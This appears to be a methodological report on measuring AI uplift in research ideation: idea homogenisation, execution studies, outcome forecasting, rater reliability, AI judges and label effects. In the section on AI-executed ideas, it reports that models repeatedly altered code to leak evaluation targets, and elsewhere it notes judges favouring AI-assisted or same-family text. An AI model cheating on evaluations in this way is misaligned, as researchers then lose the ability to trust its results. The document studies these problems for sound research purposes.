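Newer models may repeat themselves less. Bao and colleagues tested 26 models and found that those that answer without reasoning first produced very similar hypotheses for the same paper, while those that reason first covered a wider range. But every model was less likely than people to propose a null hypothesis, which predicts that two things are unrelated or that a treatment has no effect. A set of hypotheses can therefore be varied by one measure and still include few null hypotheses.

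Embeddings are also a poor substitute for a rater's judgement of novelty. Bao and colleagues took pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated differently and checked whether automatic measures could pick the more novel one. Distance between embeddings and the other measures they tried did about as well as chance. An idea can be unlike everything else in a set because it is original or because it is badly confused.

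When people take suggestions from AI, their work can become more alike too. Doshi and Hauser (2024) randomly assigned short-story writers to receive no AI ideas, one, or up to five. Readers found the stories by writers with access to AI ideas more creative and enjoyable, but those stories were also more similar to each other.

Product ideas show a similar pattern. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), potential customers were more willing to buy products proposed by AI than those proposed by people. A further test indicated that better sales pitches did not explain the difference. But the AI ideas were much more similar to one another. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an extreme case involving toys, in which only 6% of ChatGPT's ideas were unique, compared with all of the human ideas.

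These results are compatible because an average rating doesn't measure repetition. If ten researchers each have a different idea with a 10% chance of leading to a breakthrough, the chance of at least one breakthrough is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If an AI then gives eight of them the same better idea, with a 20% chance, and the other two keep their own, the average chance per researcher's idea rises from 10% to 18%. But the field is now pursuing three ideas instead of ten, so its chance of at least one breakthrough falls to 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 35%.

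The example is deliberately harsh because it assumes that eight teams working on one idea succeed or fail together. Real teams would carry out the idea differently, and some might succeed where others failed. The overlap would also usually be smaller. *Doom Researching* (2026) cites a meta-analysis by de Rooij and Biskjaer that combined 61 results from 19 studies. It found a small but statistically significant tendency for AI use to make ideas more alike, and the effect was stronger when the task limited what people could propose. *Doom Researching* argues that research is such a task, which is plausible, but the meta-analysis did not establish it.

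Bao and colleagues looked for signs of this in 39 million papers published between 2010 and 2025, focusing on medicine and social science. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share of abstracts that reported no null findings rose in both fields, reversing an earlier decline. In medicine, where AI use was higher, the range of topics widened and then narrowed. The timing is consistent with an effect of AI, but there is no comparable group of scientists without access to it. Funding priorities and journal policies could also have changed over the same years.

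Besides comparing average ratings, a study can count the distinct ideas in each condition to see whether AI makes research ideas more alike. The sets should be the same size, because larger sets contain more duplicates. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) describes a system that generates candidate ideas for each researcher separately, then selects a portfolio across the whole group so that the ideas still suit each researcher but overlap less.

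## Do ideas that are rated highly lead to better research?

An execution study checks experts' ratings of ideas by having researchers carry out the ideas and reviewers rate the results. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) reports an execution study of 43 ideas from the 2024 rating study, 19 by experts and 24 by an AI system. The AI system's ideas had scored higher for novelty than the experts' in the 2024 study.

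The 43 researchers who carried out the ideas could choose topics but not ideas. Each got a random idea from a preferred topic, with no indication of who or what had written it. They had three months to run the experiments and write a paper of at least four pages, and spent 103 hours on average. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote four or five reviews of each project. These are the average scores before and after execution:

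| Score (1–10) | Human ideas, before → after | Change | AI ideas, before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 → 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 → 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 → 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 → 3.41 | −1.98 |

All four scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas, and the AI ideas went from ahead to behind on each one.

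The study by Si and colleagues is good evidence that the AI ideas lost their lead, but weak evidence that the human ideas were better. In the more cautious of their two analyses, which averaged the reviews of each project, none of the final differences between human and AI ideas was statistically significant. When they treated all 181 reviews as separate data points, the human ideas were significantly better on excitement, effectiveness, technical soundness and the overall score, but not on novelty.

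The fall is statistically clearer partly because it adds the AI ideas' starting lead to their final deficit. On effectiveness, they started 1.17 points ahead and finished 0.66 behind, so they fell 1.83 points further than the human ideas. If the starting lead was inflated by luck, so was the fall.

The study reused the 2024 ideas, so it also covers only one older model and one narrow kind of research. Like the rating study, it doesn't measure uplift.

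### Did the ideas survive execution?

An idea can fail because the person carrying it out changes it or does a poor job. Si and colleagues let participants change experimental details but not the proposed method, and reviewed every change. Participants made about three changes per project in both groups, such as switching to a newer model or dropping a dataset that did not exist. One idea was so vague that the participant had to invent the method, so Si and colleagues ended that project and excluded it.

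Reviewers also compared each paper with an outline of the original idea. They scored faithfulness to the idea at 6.5 out of 10 for human ideas and 6.4 for AI ideas, and gave both groups the same average score for code quality. Participants with human ideas worked longer (113 hours versus 94), which may have raised their scores a little. Participants with AI ideas said they knew their topics slightly better.

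In six of the AI ideas and none of the human ones, the participants replaced human judgement of a model's outputs with automatic scoring to save time and money. One of these ideas proposed recruiting native speakers of several languages, which a reviewer had singled out as a possible major contribution. After execution, a reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. The idea was partly at fault, because the instructions had asked for projects that would fit into three months. Leaving out all six ideas barely changed the average fall in the overall score, which was 1.98 points with them and 2.01 without.

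### What reviewers noticed afterwards

Before execution, reviewers often assumed that a method would work. One wrote that an idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that this was hard to predict. After execution, almost all reviewers considered the results, and one gave a low overall score to a method that barely improved on a simple prompt. They also noticed missing comparisons with existing methods, unsuitable metrics and heavy computing requirements, which the earlier reviews had almost entirely overlooked.

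Nobody could have known the results in advance, but a careful reader might have spotted some of the other problems in the proposal. For example, a reader can see whether a plan includes only weak comparisons before anyone runs the experiment. Asking raters to check the plan in detail might therefore make their scores more accurate for little extra effort.

Scores given before execution were poor predictors of scores given afterward. The correlation between the two overall scores was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. AI ideas rated more exciting before execution tended to be rated less exciting afterward (a correlation of −0.32). With so few projects, the true correlations could still be moderately positive.

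### Selection on a noisy score

A highly rated idea can also disappoint for a purely statistical reason. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between ideas. The rest is luck, such as getting a generous reviewer. Ideas at the top of a ranking tend to be both good and lucky, and a new set of reviewers won't repeat the luck. On average:

expected true standing = reliability × rated standing

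Suppose the reliability is 0.4 and the chosen idea scores 2 standard deviations above average. Its expected true score is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 standard deviations above average, so its score should fall by 1.2 standard deviations when it is measured accurately, even if nothing is wrong with the idea.

The expected fall in score is larger when an idea is chosen from a larger pool. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 200 ideas scores about 2.75 standard deviations above average and should fall by 1.65. The best of three ideas scores about 0.85 above average and should fall by 0.5. In 2024, the AI system chose from about 200 distinct ideas per topic, while most of the experts thought of an idea on the spot. The expected fall could therefore have been larger for the AI ideas.

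The execution study did not test this argument, which also has a weakness. The reviewers had not chosen the ideas they scored. A language model had ranked them, or the first author had picked them by hand. If the model's mistakes were unrelated to the reviewers' mistakes, the lucky ideas would have lost their advantage when the reviewers first rated them, before anyone ran an experiment. Selection explains the later fall in scores only if the same misleading features, such as a confident description of a complicated method, raised both the model's rankings and the reviewers' first scores. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

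There is more direct evidence that luck affected which ideas the participants got. In the full 2024 study by Si and colleagues, the average score per idea for expected effectiveness was 5.10 for human ideas and 5.48 and 5.57 for the two sets of AI ideas, a lead of 0.4 to 0.5 points. Among the 43 ideas in the execution study, the lead was 1.17 points, because the random draw had happened to pick AI ideas with high ratings and human ideas with fairly low ones. If the extra lead came entirely from luck in the ratings, it would account for 0.7 to 0.8 points of the 1.83-point difference between the falls in AI and human scores, leaving about one point unexplained.

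Having new reviewers rate the original proposals could show how much of the fall comes from chance in individual reviewers' ratings, but it wouldn't reveal mistakes that all reviewers share. To test for those, a study would have to carry out AI ideas drawn at random from the whole pool, instead of the ones that a model or a person rated highest.

### Can anyone predict which idea will work?

If people or models could predict results accurately, a study could skip most of the research. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) asked 25 experts which of two published ideas had performed better on a set of benchmarks. Five experts judged each pair, spending about nine minutes each. Their majority vote was right on 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%), no better than chance. Even the best expert on each topic, whom Wen and colleagues identified after seeing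 the answers, was right only 60% of the time.

A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs, with a tool for finding related papers, was right on 29 of the 45 (64.4%). On the full test of 1,585 pairs, it was right 77% of the time. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy hardly depended on which idea in a pair was newer. This matters because both ideas came from the same paper, so a model could have scored well by picking the newer method. They also tested the system on 33 unpublished pairs, each matching an existing method against an idea that researchers had carried out. It got 21 right, and guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

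Training on past results continued to help in 2026. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a small model this way, and it picked the better of two ideas 77.1% of the time. GPT-5, without such training, did so 61.1% of the time.

Newer models can predict experiment results fairly well without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AI models propose and carry out changes to machine-learning programs, then asked five current models to predict the effects of 269 of those changes. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction of the effect correctly for 82% of them. Its predictions had an R² of 0.49, meaning they accounted for about half of the variation in the actual results.

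Bansal and colleagues use R² to estimate the benefit of choosing ideas by a model's predictions. If predictions and results follow a bell curve, the model's top-ranked idea improves on the average idea by √R² times as much as the best idea does, on average. That fraction is 70% for Opus 5.5 (√0.49) and 36% for Kimi K3, the weakest of the five models.

The results of real research ideas are probably harder to predict. The models that proposed these changes tried to make half of them harmful, so the good and bad ideas were easier to tell apart than in a set where people hope every idea will work. Each experiment ran only once, for at most 15 minutes, so some of the results were noise.

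In the natural sciences, *SciPredict* (2026) found that some models predicted experimental results slightly better than experts did. But the experts were better at judging which results they could predict. They were right 80% of the time on questions they considered predictable and 5% of the time on those they didn't. A forecaster with that ability could show which experiments still need to be run, even if its average accuracy was modest.

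A small experiment can also improve a forecast. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) gave an AI research agent a fixed budget and a model to help choose which candidates to run. The agent's average score on a set of research tasks rose from 0.684 to 0.711, and to 0.729 when the model could run small pilots first.

### Letting AI carry out the ideas

AI can also execute the ideas, which removes the 100 hours of human work. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns written ideas into code and runs hundreds of experiments. They applied it to two problems: training a small language model faster and improving another model's mathematical reasoning. AI models proposed new ideas after seeing earlier results. Accuracy in mathematics rose from 48.0% to 69.4%, just above the 68.8% achieved by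 the best student in a Stanford class with the same assignment. Training time fell from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, but the human record was 2.1 minutes.

The measured quality of an idea depended partly on which model carried it out. For the mathematics problem, 84% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas produced a valid result when Sonnet carried them out itself, but only 42% did when GPT-5 carried them out. Bansal and colleagues found much less difference between models for the small, precisely described changes they tested. Two models got nearly the same result for 58 of 66 ideas.

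Research proposals are often vaguer than that. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026) warns that an agent may fill in a missing detail without saying so and produce working code for a different method. An automatic execution study therefore needs to check that the code implements the proposed method, as the human study did. It also needs to guard against cheating. While developing their system, Si, Yang and colleagues repeatedly found that models had changed the code in a way that leaked the text they were supposed to predict, so they locked the evaluation settings and changed how the final test worked.

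Automatic execution works best when a benchmark can score the result. If the result is an explanation or a new question, somebody still has to judge it.

### Acceptance, citations and replication

A study could also wait to see whether journals accept the papers, other scientists cite them and other laboratories replicate them. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, point out that acceptance and citations depend on the execution, writing, timing and authors as well as the idea, and come months or years later. By then, people may no longer use the AI model being studied. The execution study came out about a year after the model that generated its ideas.

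Acceptance is also a crude measure because each paper provides only a yes or a no. If AI raised the chance of acceptance from 25% to 35%, a trial would need about 330 papers in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Citations contain more information, but famous authors and fashionable topics attract them regardless of quality. A successful replication shows that a result holds, but trivial results can also replicate, and researchers running a study would have to pay for most replications themselves.

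Another delayed measure is whether other researchers later pursue the same idea. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared ideas that models proposed from the literature up to a certain date with later papers on 52 topics. Models from the older Qwen2.5 family scored higher than GPT-4.1, but their ideas were also broader, and a broad idea is more likely to match a later paper. Li, Tang and colleagues could not tell how much this raised the scores. A match also doesn't show whether the idea worked.

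Publication can also distort attempts to separate ideas from execution. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (Li, 2026) compared 912 economics papers written entirely by AI with 41 human papers from two leading journals. AI judges rated the human papers 2.23 standard deviations higher on ideas and 0.90 higher on execution, and Li attributes about 71% of the total gap to ideas. But the judges of ideas had been trained on publication decisions, and top journals had already accepted the human papers, so the idea scores are biased in the human papers' favour.

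These outcomes show what AI contributed only if the study also controls who has access to AI, which becomes harder the longer the study has to wait for the outcomes.

### What an execution study costs

Si and colleagues paid participants $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, and reviewers $50 per review. That comes to about $123,000 for 43 projects, or $2,850 per project, before computing costs. By comparison, three ratings of an unexecuted idea in the 2024 study cost $75. At $100 an hour, the participants' time alone would have cost about $440,000.

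Executing a random subset of the ideas would make a larger trial affordable. If 100 people each wrote an idea with AI and 100 wrote one without, executing all 200 at $2,850 each would cost $570,000, while executing 20 from each condition would cost $114,000. The subset has to be random within each condition, because picking the highest-rated ideas would bring back the selection problem and reveal nothing about ideas that raters had underestimated.

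The disadvantage is lower precision, because with a fifth as many projects the margin of error is about 2.2 (√5) times as wide. The execution study had roughly 20 projects per condition, and its final differences of about 0.6 points could have been due to chance. With a subset of that size, only a large uplift would be detectable.

Forecasts for every idea, including those that nobody carries out, can recover some of the lost precision. If a study executes *n* of the *N* ideas in a condition and adjusts for forecasts with a given R², the result is about as precise as executing this many ideas without forecasts:

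1 / ((1 − R²)/*n* + R²/*N*)

Executing 20 of 100 ideas and using forecasts with an R² of 0.49 gives an effective sample size of about 33 ideas. Forecasts of open-ended research may be much less accurate. Experts' overall scores of the human ideas had a correlation of only 0.16 with results. Ratings that weak have an R² of about 0.03, which leaves the effective sample size at about 20.

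## How far do expert raters agree, and can an AI judge replace them?

Rating studies and execution studies both end with expert scores, and experts often score the same work very differently. Random disagreement doesn't favour either condition, but it means a study needs many more works to detect the same uplift. Raters can also share a bias, which adding more works won't remove.

### Reliability and the number of raters

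If a single rater's scores have reliability *r* (the share of their variation that reflects real differences between works), the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability *R* of the average of *k* independent raters:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.3, the average of five raters' scores has a reliability of 1.5/2.2, or about 0.68. Averaging helps because the raters' errors partly cancel out, while the quality of the work stays the same. Each extra rater helps less, so ten raters reach only 0.81.

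Noise spreads the scores out, which makes a real difference look smaller. A true difference of *d* standard deviations shrinks to *d* × √R in the scores. As a rule of thumb, the number of works a study needs per condition is about 16 divided by the square of this shrunken difference, for an 80% chance of detecting it with a two-sided 5% test. If the true difference is 0.5 standard deviations, one rater (R = 0.3) shrinks it to about 0.27, and the study needs about 213 works per condition. With five raters, the difference shrinks to 0.41 and the study needs 94. With perfect raters, it would need 64.

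More raters per work means fewer works but more ratings. At the prices in the 2024 study of research ideas by Si and colleagues, $300 per idea and $25 per review, the costs would be:

| Raters per work | Reliability | Works per condition | Ratings per condition | Cost per condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 213 | 213 | $69,000 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 139 | 278 | $49,000 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 114 | 342 | $43,000 |
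| 5 | 0.68 | 94 | 470 | $40,000 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 79 | 790 | $43,000 |

The cheapest number of raters per work is roughly √[(cost of a work ÷ cost of a rating) × (1 − r)/r], which is about five here. This number rises with the cost of the work. In the execution study, each project cost about $2,650 before reviews and each review cost $50, so the same formula gives about 11 reviewers per project, but the study used four or five.

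### How much expert reviewers disagree

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the 2014 committees made different decisions on 43 of 166 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 2021 committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Committees accepting papers at random would have disagreed on about 35%. Both times, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

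Accept-or-reject decisions exaggerate the disagreement, because a small difference of opinion can tip a borderline paper either way. The scores are more informative. In 2021, the two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.575 before reviewers discussed the papers. From public records, Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, found that papers that year had 3.88 reviews on average. Running the Spearman-Brown formula backwards gives the reliability of one reviewer:

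r = R / (k − (k − 1)R) = 0.575 / (3.88 − 2.88 × 0.575) ≈ 0.26

Reviewers outside machine learning agree about as much. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies of journals and found an average reliability of 0.34. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) cites reliabilities of 0.17 to 0.37 for a single reviewer of research grants. At those levels, an application would need 6 to 15 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.75.

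An *r* of 0.3 is therefore a reasonable assumption for papers and full proposals, but it may be too optimistic for short ideas. Si and colleagues found that reviewers agreed with each other 56% of the time on ideas, compared with 66–72% on conference papers. Chance agreement would be 50%. Some qualities, such as feasibility, are especially hard to judge. *Evaluating LLMs' Divergent Thinking Capabilities for Scientific Idea Generation with Minimal Context* (2024) had six experts rate 22 ideas about partial differential equations. Even the average of their feasibility ratings had a reliability of only 0.45, which implies about 0.12 for one expert.

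Correcting for harsh and lenient raters removes only a little of this noise. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that leniency accounted for about 9% of the variation in the 2014 scores, while individual reviewers' opinions of particular papers accounted for 46%. Using more specialised raters may not help. Hesselberg and colleagues studied 134,991 grant reviews from four Norwegian funders and found that reviewers picked for their subject expertise disagreed slightly more than general panel members did.

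Letting raters talk before they score makes them look more reliable than they are. Huang attributed 38–58% of the variation in scores at another conference, ICLR, to paper quality. But those were final scores, which reviewers could change after seeing each other's, and any resulting convergence counts as quality in his model. An uplift study should collect every score before any discussion.

### Changing standards and personal taste

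Raters also score the same idea differently at different times. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate two sets of seven ideas, typically about three weeks apart. Six ideas in each set came from an AI system. The seventh was a control taken from a published paper, which appeared in both sets without the researchers being told it would. Their two overall scores for it had a reliability of only 0.59. A change in one person's score had to exceed 4.4 points out of 10 to be clearly more than noise.

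The average score for the control idea rose by 0.44 points (95% interval −0.12 to 1.01). The researchers may have become more generous, but the rise could also be chance. Between the two sets, Zhang and colleagues adjusted an AI evaluator to match the first ratings and used it to choose the next AI ideas, which scored 0.29 points higher than the first ones. Subtracting each researcher's change on the control idea turns that gain into a loss of 0.16 points (−0.77 to 0.45).

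That interval is wide enough that the evaluator may still have helped. It is wide partly because the correction relies on a single control idea per person. An uplift study can avoid most of the problem if raters score both conditions in the same weeks and in mixed order. If the ratings must come in waves, each wave should include several control works.

Personal taste is harder to remove through study design. Bao and colleagues found that the scientists they surveyed preferred hypotheses similar to their own. Senior scientists were less willing to adopt AI ideas, although they didn't rate the quality of those ideas any lower. Asking "Would you work on this?" therefore measures something besides quality. If AI steers people towards mainstream ideas, raters with mainstream tastes may score those ideas higher, and their shared preference will raise the reliability calculated with the Spearman-Brown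 formula.

Cortes and Lawrence make the same point with an extreme example: two committees that accepted papers for having many references would agree with each other and still be wrong. They also found that, among 414 papers accepted in 2014, reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with later citations (the correlation was 0.05). But among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. Reviewers seem better at recognising weak papers than at picking the best ones, so expert ratings may be more useful for measuring whether AI prevents bad work than whether it produces outstanding work.

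### Student teams with and without AI

The study of student proposals that Chen, Pradhan and colleagues published in October 2026 had several of these problems. They gave 20 questions about machine learning and language processing to 35 teams, 18 working with AI and 17 without. Each team wrote a one-page proposal and revised it a week later, making 70 proposals in all. Human reviewers scored them from 1 to 5 on novelty, feasibility, detail and clarity, breadth of application, soundness and overall quality, and ranked the proposals that addressed the same question.

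The AI teams scored 0.04 points higher overall, with a 95% interval from −0.31 to 0.40. They did slightly better on soundness and novelty and slightly worse on the other three qualities, but all these differences could be due to chance. The scores had a standard deviation of about half a point, so the interval includes anything from a moderate harm to a fairly large benefit. With 17 or 18 teams per condition, the difference had to be about 0.95 standard deviations for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

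The two conditions shared only one of the 20 questions. This is the main weakness, and a larger sample would not have fixed it. One question asked for a model to predict house prices, while another asked how an AI system could generate novel research ideas. If the AI teams had harder questions, the scores could hide a real benefit. The rankings can't show whether this happened, because reviewers ranked proposals only against others on the same question. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as an association, not as the effect of AI.

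The AI teams may also have been smaller. The questionnaire records list 19 students in the AI condition and 31 in the other condition, with almost the same number of teams in each, but the records don't reliably cover everyone. If many AI teams consisted of one student and a chatbot, equal scores would mean that AI had roughly replaced a partner.

The evidence on revision is better because each team is compared with itself on the same question. Revising raised overall quality by 0.18 points (0.07 to 0.30). The AI teams' scores rose from 3.39 to 3.52 and the other teams' from 3.29 to 3.53, and the difference between these gains was not significant. So if a study lets only one condition revise, the benefit of a second draft could easily look like the benefit of AI.

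Undergraduates' proposals ranked above those of graduate students on the same questions, which could reflect differences between the two classes. In questionnaires, the students who used AI rated it as more helpful than they had expected but said it sped up their thinking less than expected. The groups were small, and not everyone answered both times.

### Similar scores, different rankings

An AI judge is a language model that scores or ranks work in place of a human rater. It can read thousands of proposals for less than the price of one expert's afternoon. Chen and colleagues had four models apply the reviewers' rubric to the 70 proposals and compared the results with the average of the human panel:

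| Judge | Average error, in points | Average bias, in points | Correlation with panel's scores | Pairs ranked in the panel's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human reviewer | 0.57 | not reported | 0.58 | 83.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.48 | +0.23 | 0.42 | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.88 | −0.83 | 0.46 | 71.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.74 | +0.03 | 0.39 | 67.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.58 | +0.34 | 0.28 | 59.8% |

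GPT-4.1 scored proposals closer to the panel's average than a typical reviewer did, but it was worse at identifying the better proposals. It chose the panel's favourite for 55% of the questions, compared with 70% for a human reviewer. Qwen's scores were about as close to the average as a human's, but its rankings were barely related to the panel's.

This can happen because most proposals get similar scores. If the panel gives three proposals 3.0, 3.5 and 4.0, a judge that gives all of them 3.5 is wrong by only 0.33 points on average, even though it doesn't rank them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was far too harsh, but its scores followed the panel's order better than the other models' did. Uniform harshness cancels out when a study subtracts one condition's average from the other's, so agreement on order matters more for measuring uplift.

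The comparison slightly flatters the human reviewers, because the panel's average includes their own scores.

Neither measure shows whether a judge favours one condition. Averaged over all six ratings, GPT-4.1 scored the AI-assisted proposals 0.13 points higher than the others (0.01 to 0.25), while the human panel gave both conditions the same average, 3.605. They differed most on breadth of application, where GPT-4.1 put the AI-assisted proposals 0.35 points ahead and the humans put them 0.16 behind. GPT-4.1's scores varied so little that 0.13 points is about half a standard deviation, so a study that used it as the only judge would have reported an uplift of that size where the human panel found none.

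The evidence for this bias is weaker than it looks. The test treated a team's first and second drafts as independent, and a direct comparison of GPT-4.1's gap with the panel's was only marginally significant (p = 0.059). The conditions also had different questions, so GPT-4.1 may have scored proposals on some questions higher than the humans did, regardless of condition. Chen and colleagues reported this test for only one of the four judges. If the bias is real, though, adding proposals would only make the false uplift look more certain.

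An AI judge could be responding to traces that AI leaves in the text. Language models that saw only a proposal's question and method correctly guessed whether it came from the AI condition up to 67% of the time, compared with 51% for always guessing "AI". Human raters may be able to guess too, and their guesses can change their scores for reasons other than the traces themselves.

### How well could a perfect judge do?

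Part of the disagreement between AI judges and experts comes from noise in the experts' judgments. Suppose each expert independently picks the better of two works 70% of the time. Two experts will then agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of pairs, and a judge that was always right would agree with an individual expert on only 70%.

*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) found nearly the same figures for research reports written by AI. Experts agreed with each other 58% of the time and with an AI judge 68% of the time, so the judge was close to the highest possible score. But the test used only ten pairs of reports, and the interval for the judge's agreement rate is 54% to 80%.

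Unreliable expert ratings also limit how well a judge's scores can correlate with them. If a single scientist's ratings have a reliability of 0.3, even a perfect judge would reach a correlation of only √0.3, or about 0.55. Bao and colleagues tried three AI judges, and all fell well short of that, with no correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any of the qualities they rated. The judges gave nearly everything a score slightly above the middle of the scale, and telling them to use extreme scores hardly changed this.

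Training on experts' ratings worked better. Bao and colleagues trained a small model on the scientists' preferences. The biology and social science versions picked the hypothesis that a scientist had rated higher in 62% to 69% of pairs. Two conference reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time, but they were judging papers rather than hypotheses, so this doesn't establish that the model matches a human at the same task.

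Some comparisons make AI judges look better than they are. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts' scores for 50 proposals had a correlation of 0.56 with each other, and the three best AI judges had correlations of 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average. These figures aren't directly comparable, because an average contains less noise than one person's scores and is easier to match. A third expert of the same quality would have a correlation of about 0.63 with the average (0.56/√0.78), which is higher than any of the AI judges had.

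### Scores or pairs?

Instead of giving scores, raters can read two works side by side and choose the better one. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Ideation Arena*, collected over 6,000 such choices from 105 computer scientists, who compared ideas from AI systems without knowing which system had produced them. The Bradley-Terry model turns the choices into a strength *s* for each system:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

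If A's strength is 1 higher than B's, A should win about 73% of the time. The model can also rank systems that raters never compared directly.

Experts who judged the same pair agreed only 56.8% of the time, but the overall ranking was very stable. Rankings based on a random half of the experts had an average correlation of 0.98 with the full ranking. Each system took part in more than 400 comparisons, so most of the noise averaged out. An uplift study comparing two conditions can also benefit from this averaging, even if its verdict on any single proposal is unreliable.

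The best of 14 AI judges matched the experts' overall preferences 72.6% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other on 56.8% of pairs. These two figures probably cover different sets of pairs, so we can't use them to tell whether the judge beat a human. The agreement figure came only from pairs that several experts had judged. If it held for all pairs, even a perfect judge could match an individual expert on at most 68%. The judges did worst on feasibility, where the best reached 64.6% and the experts also agreed least.

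When raters choose between two works instead of scoring each one, it doesn't matter whether they are harsh or lenient, and an AI judge can't give everything the same score. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) cites earlier studies in which AI judges agreed with people more closely on comparisons than on scores. But preferences, unlike scores, can't measure uplift in points or show whether either work reached an acceptable standard. The two works also have to address the same question, or the rater is partly choosing between questions.

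Comparisons have their own biases. A judge may favour whichever work it reads first, so *Distill, Debate, Discover* showed its AI judge every pair in both orders. Judges may also favour longer work. When two systems in *Ideation Arena* were about equally strong, experts preferred the longer proposal in 53–59% of cases, depending on the quality they were judging, and AI judges preferred it in 51–62%. People using AI may well write more, so a study should set a word limit.

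An uplift study should probably give every question to both conditions, have raters score each piece of work separately, and then have different raters compare pieces on the same question. If AI-assisted work wins the comparisons but doesn't score higher, the gain is probably small.

### When an AI judge is good enough

An AI judge is most useful when its mistakes do little harm, such as when experimenters are testing a rubric or removing incoherent entries before experts read the rest. Before using one to measure uplift, they need to compare its ratings with those of several experts on the same kind of work, separately for each condition. Good overall agreement would not have revealed GPT-4.1's apparent tendency to favor AI-assisted proposals.

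The judge should also come from a different company than the AI that participants used, because models can favour text from their own family. *IdeaScientist* found this tendency negligible in Qwen3.6-27B and higher in Claude 4.8.

Using several AI judges can make ratings more consistent without making them more accurate. *APRES* (2026) found that committees of AI reviewers could be much more consistent than the NeurIPS committees. But models with similar training may make the same mistakes, and if they do, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

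A safer method is to have the AI judge score everything and experts score a random sample from each condition. If the judge's estimate of the uplift on that sample is 0.13 points higher than the experts', the experimenters subtract 0.13 from the judge's estimate for the full set. This removes the judge's bias on average, but the experts' sample limits how precise the correction can be.

For now, using an AI judge only slightly reduces the number of expert ratings needed. The formula for combining forecasts with a sample of executed ideas also applies here, with the AI judge's scores as the forecasts. Suppose experts rate 20 of the 100 works in a condition. Adding scores from a judge that has a correlation of 0.42 with the experts, as GPT-4.1 does, makes the result about as precise as expert ratings of 23 works. With a correlation of 0.59, the highest in *IdeaScientist*, the result is about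 as precise as expert ratings of 28 works.

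## What happens when raters know or guess which work used AI?

Raters' beliefs about which work involved AI can shift every score in one condition in the same direction. The label effect is the change in a rating caused by believing that somebody used AI, when the work stays the same.

Experimenters may tell raters which work used AI, or the authors may disclose it. More often nobody tells raters, and they guess from the style, length or content. Experimenters can easily avoid telling raters, but they can only partly prevent guessing. Researchers who rate their own work always know whether they used AI.

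### How far a belief can distort the result

Suppose AI truly raises the quality of research proposals by 0.30 points, and raters deduct 0.50 points from any proposal they believe involved AI. Nobody tells them which ones did, but they guess correctly 70% of the time in both conditions. They therefore suspect AI in 70% of the AI-assisted proposals and 30% of the others, a difference of 40 percentage points. The resulting bias is:

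bias = label effect × (share suspected in the AI condition − share suspected in the other condition)

= −0.50 × (0.70 − 0.30) = −0.20

The study reports an uplift of 0.10 instead of 0.30. If the experimenters had told the raters which proposals involved AI, the bias would have been the full −0.50, and the study would have reported that AI made proposals 0.20 points worse.

Even when nobody tells raters which proposals used AI, they can shrink the measured uplift by marking down the ones they suspect. If the difference falls to a third of its size, detecting it takes about nine times as many proposals, so the study is more likely to miss it. But if raters suspect AI equally often in both conditions, the deductions cancel out, even if they suspect every proposal.

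### The same text with different labels

Experimenters measure the label effect by showing people the same text with different labels. *Penalizing Transparency?* (Cheong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) had 1,970 people rate one news article written by a person. Some saw a note saying that AI tools had assisted with it. The note lowered ratings by less than 0.15 points on a 7-point scale. Only 79% of participants later recalled correctly whether there had been a note, so the penalty among people who noticed it was probably somewhat larger.

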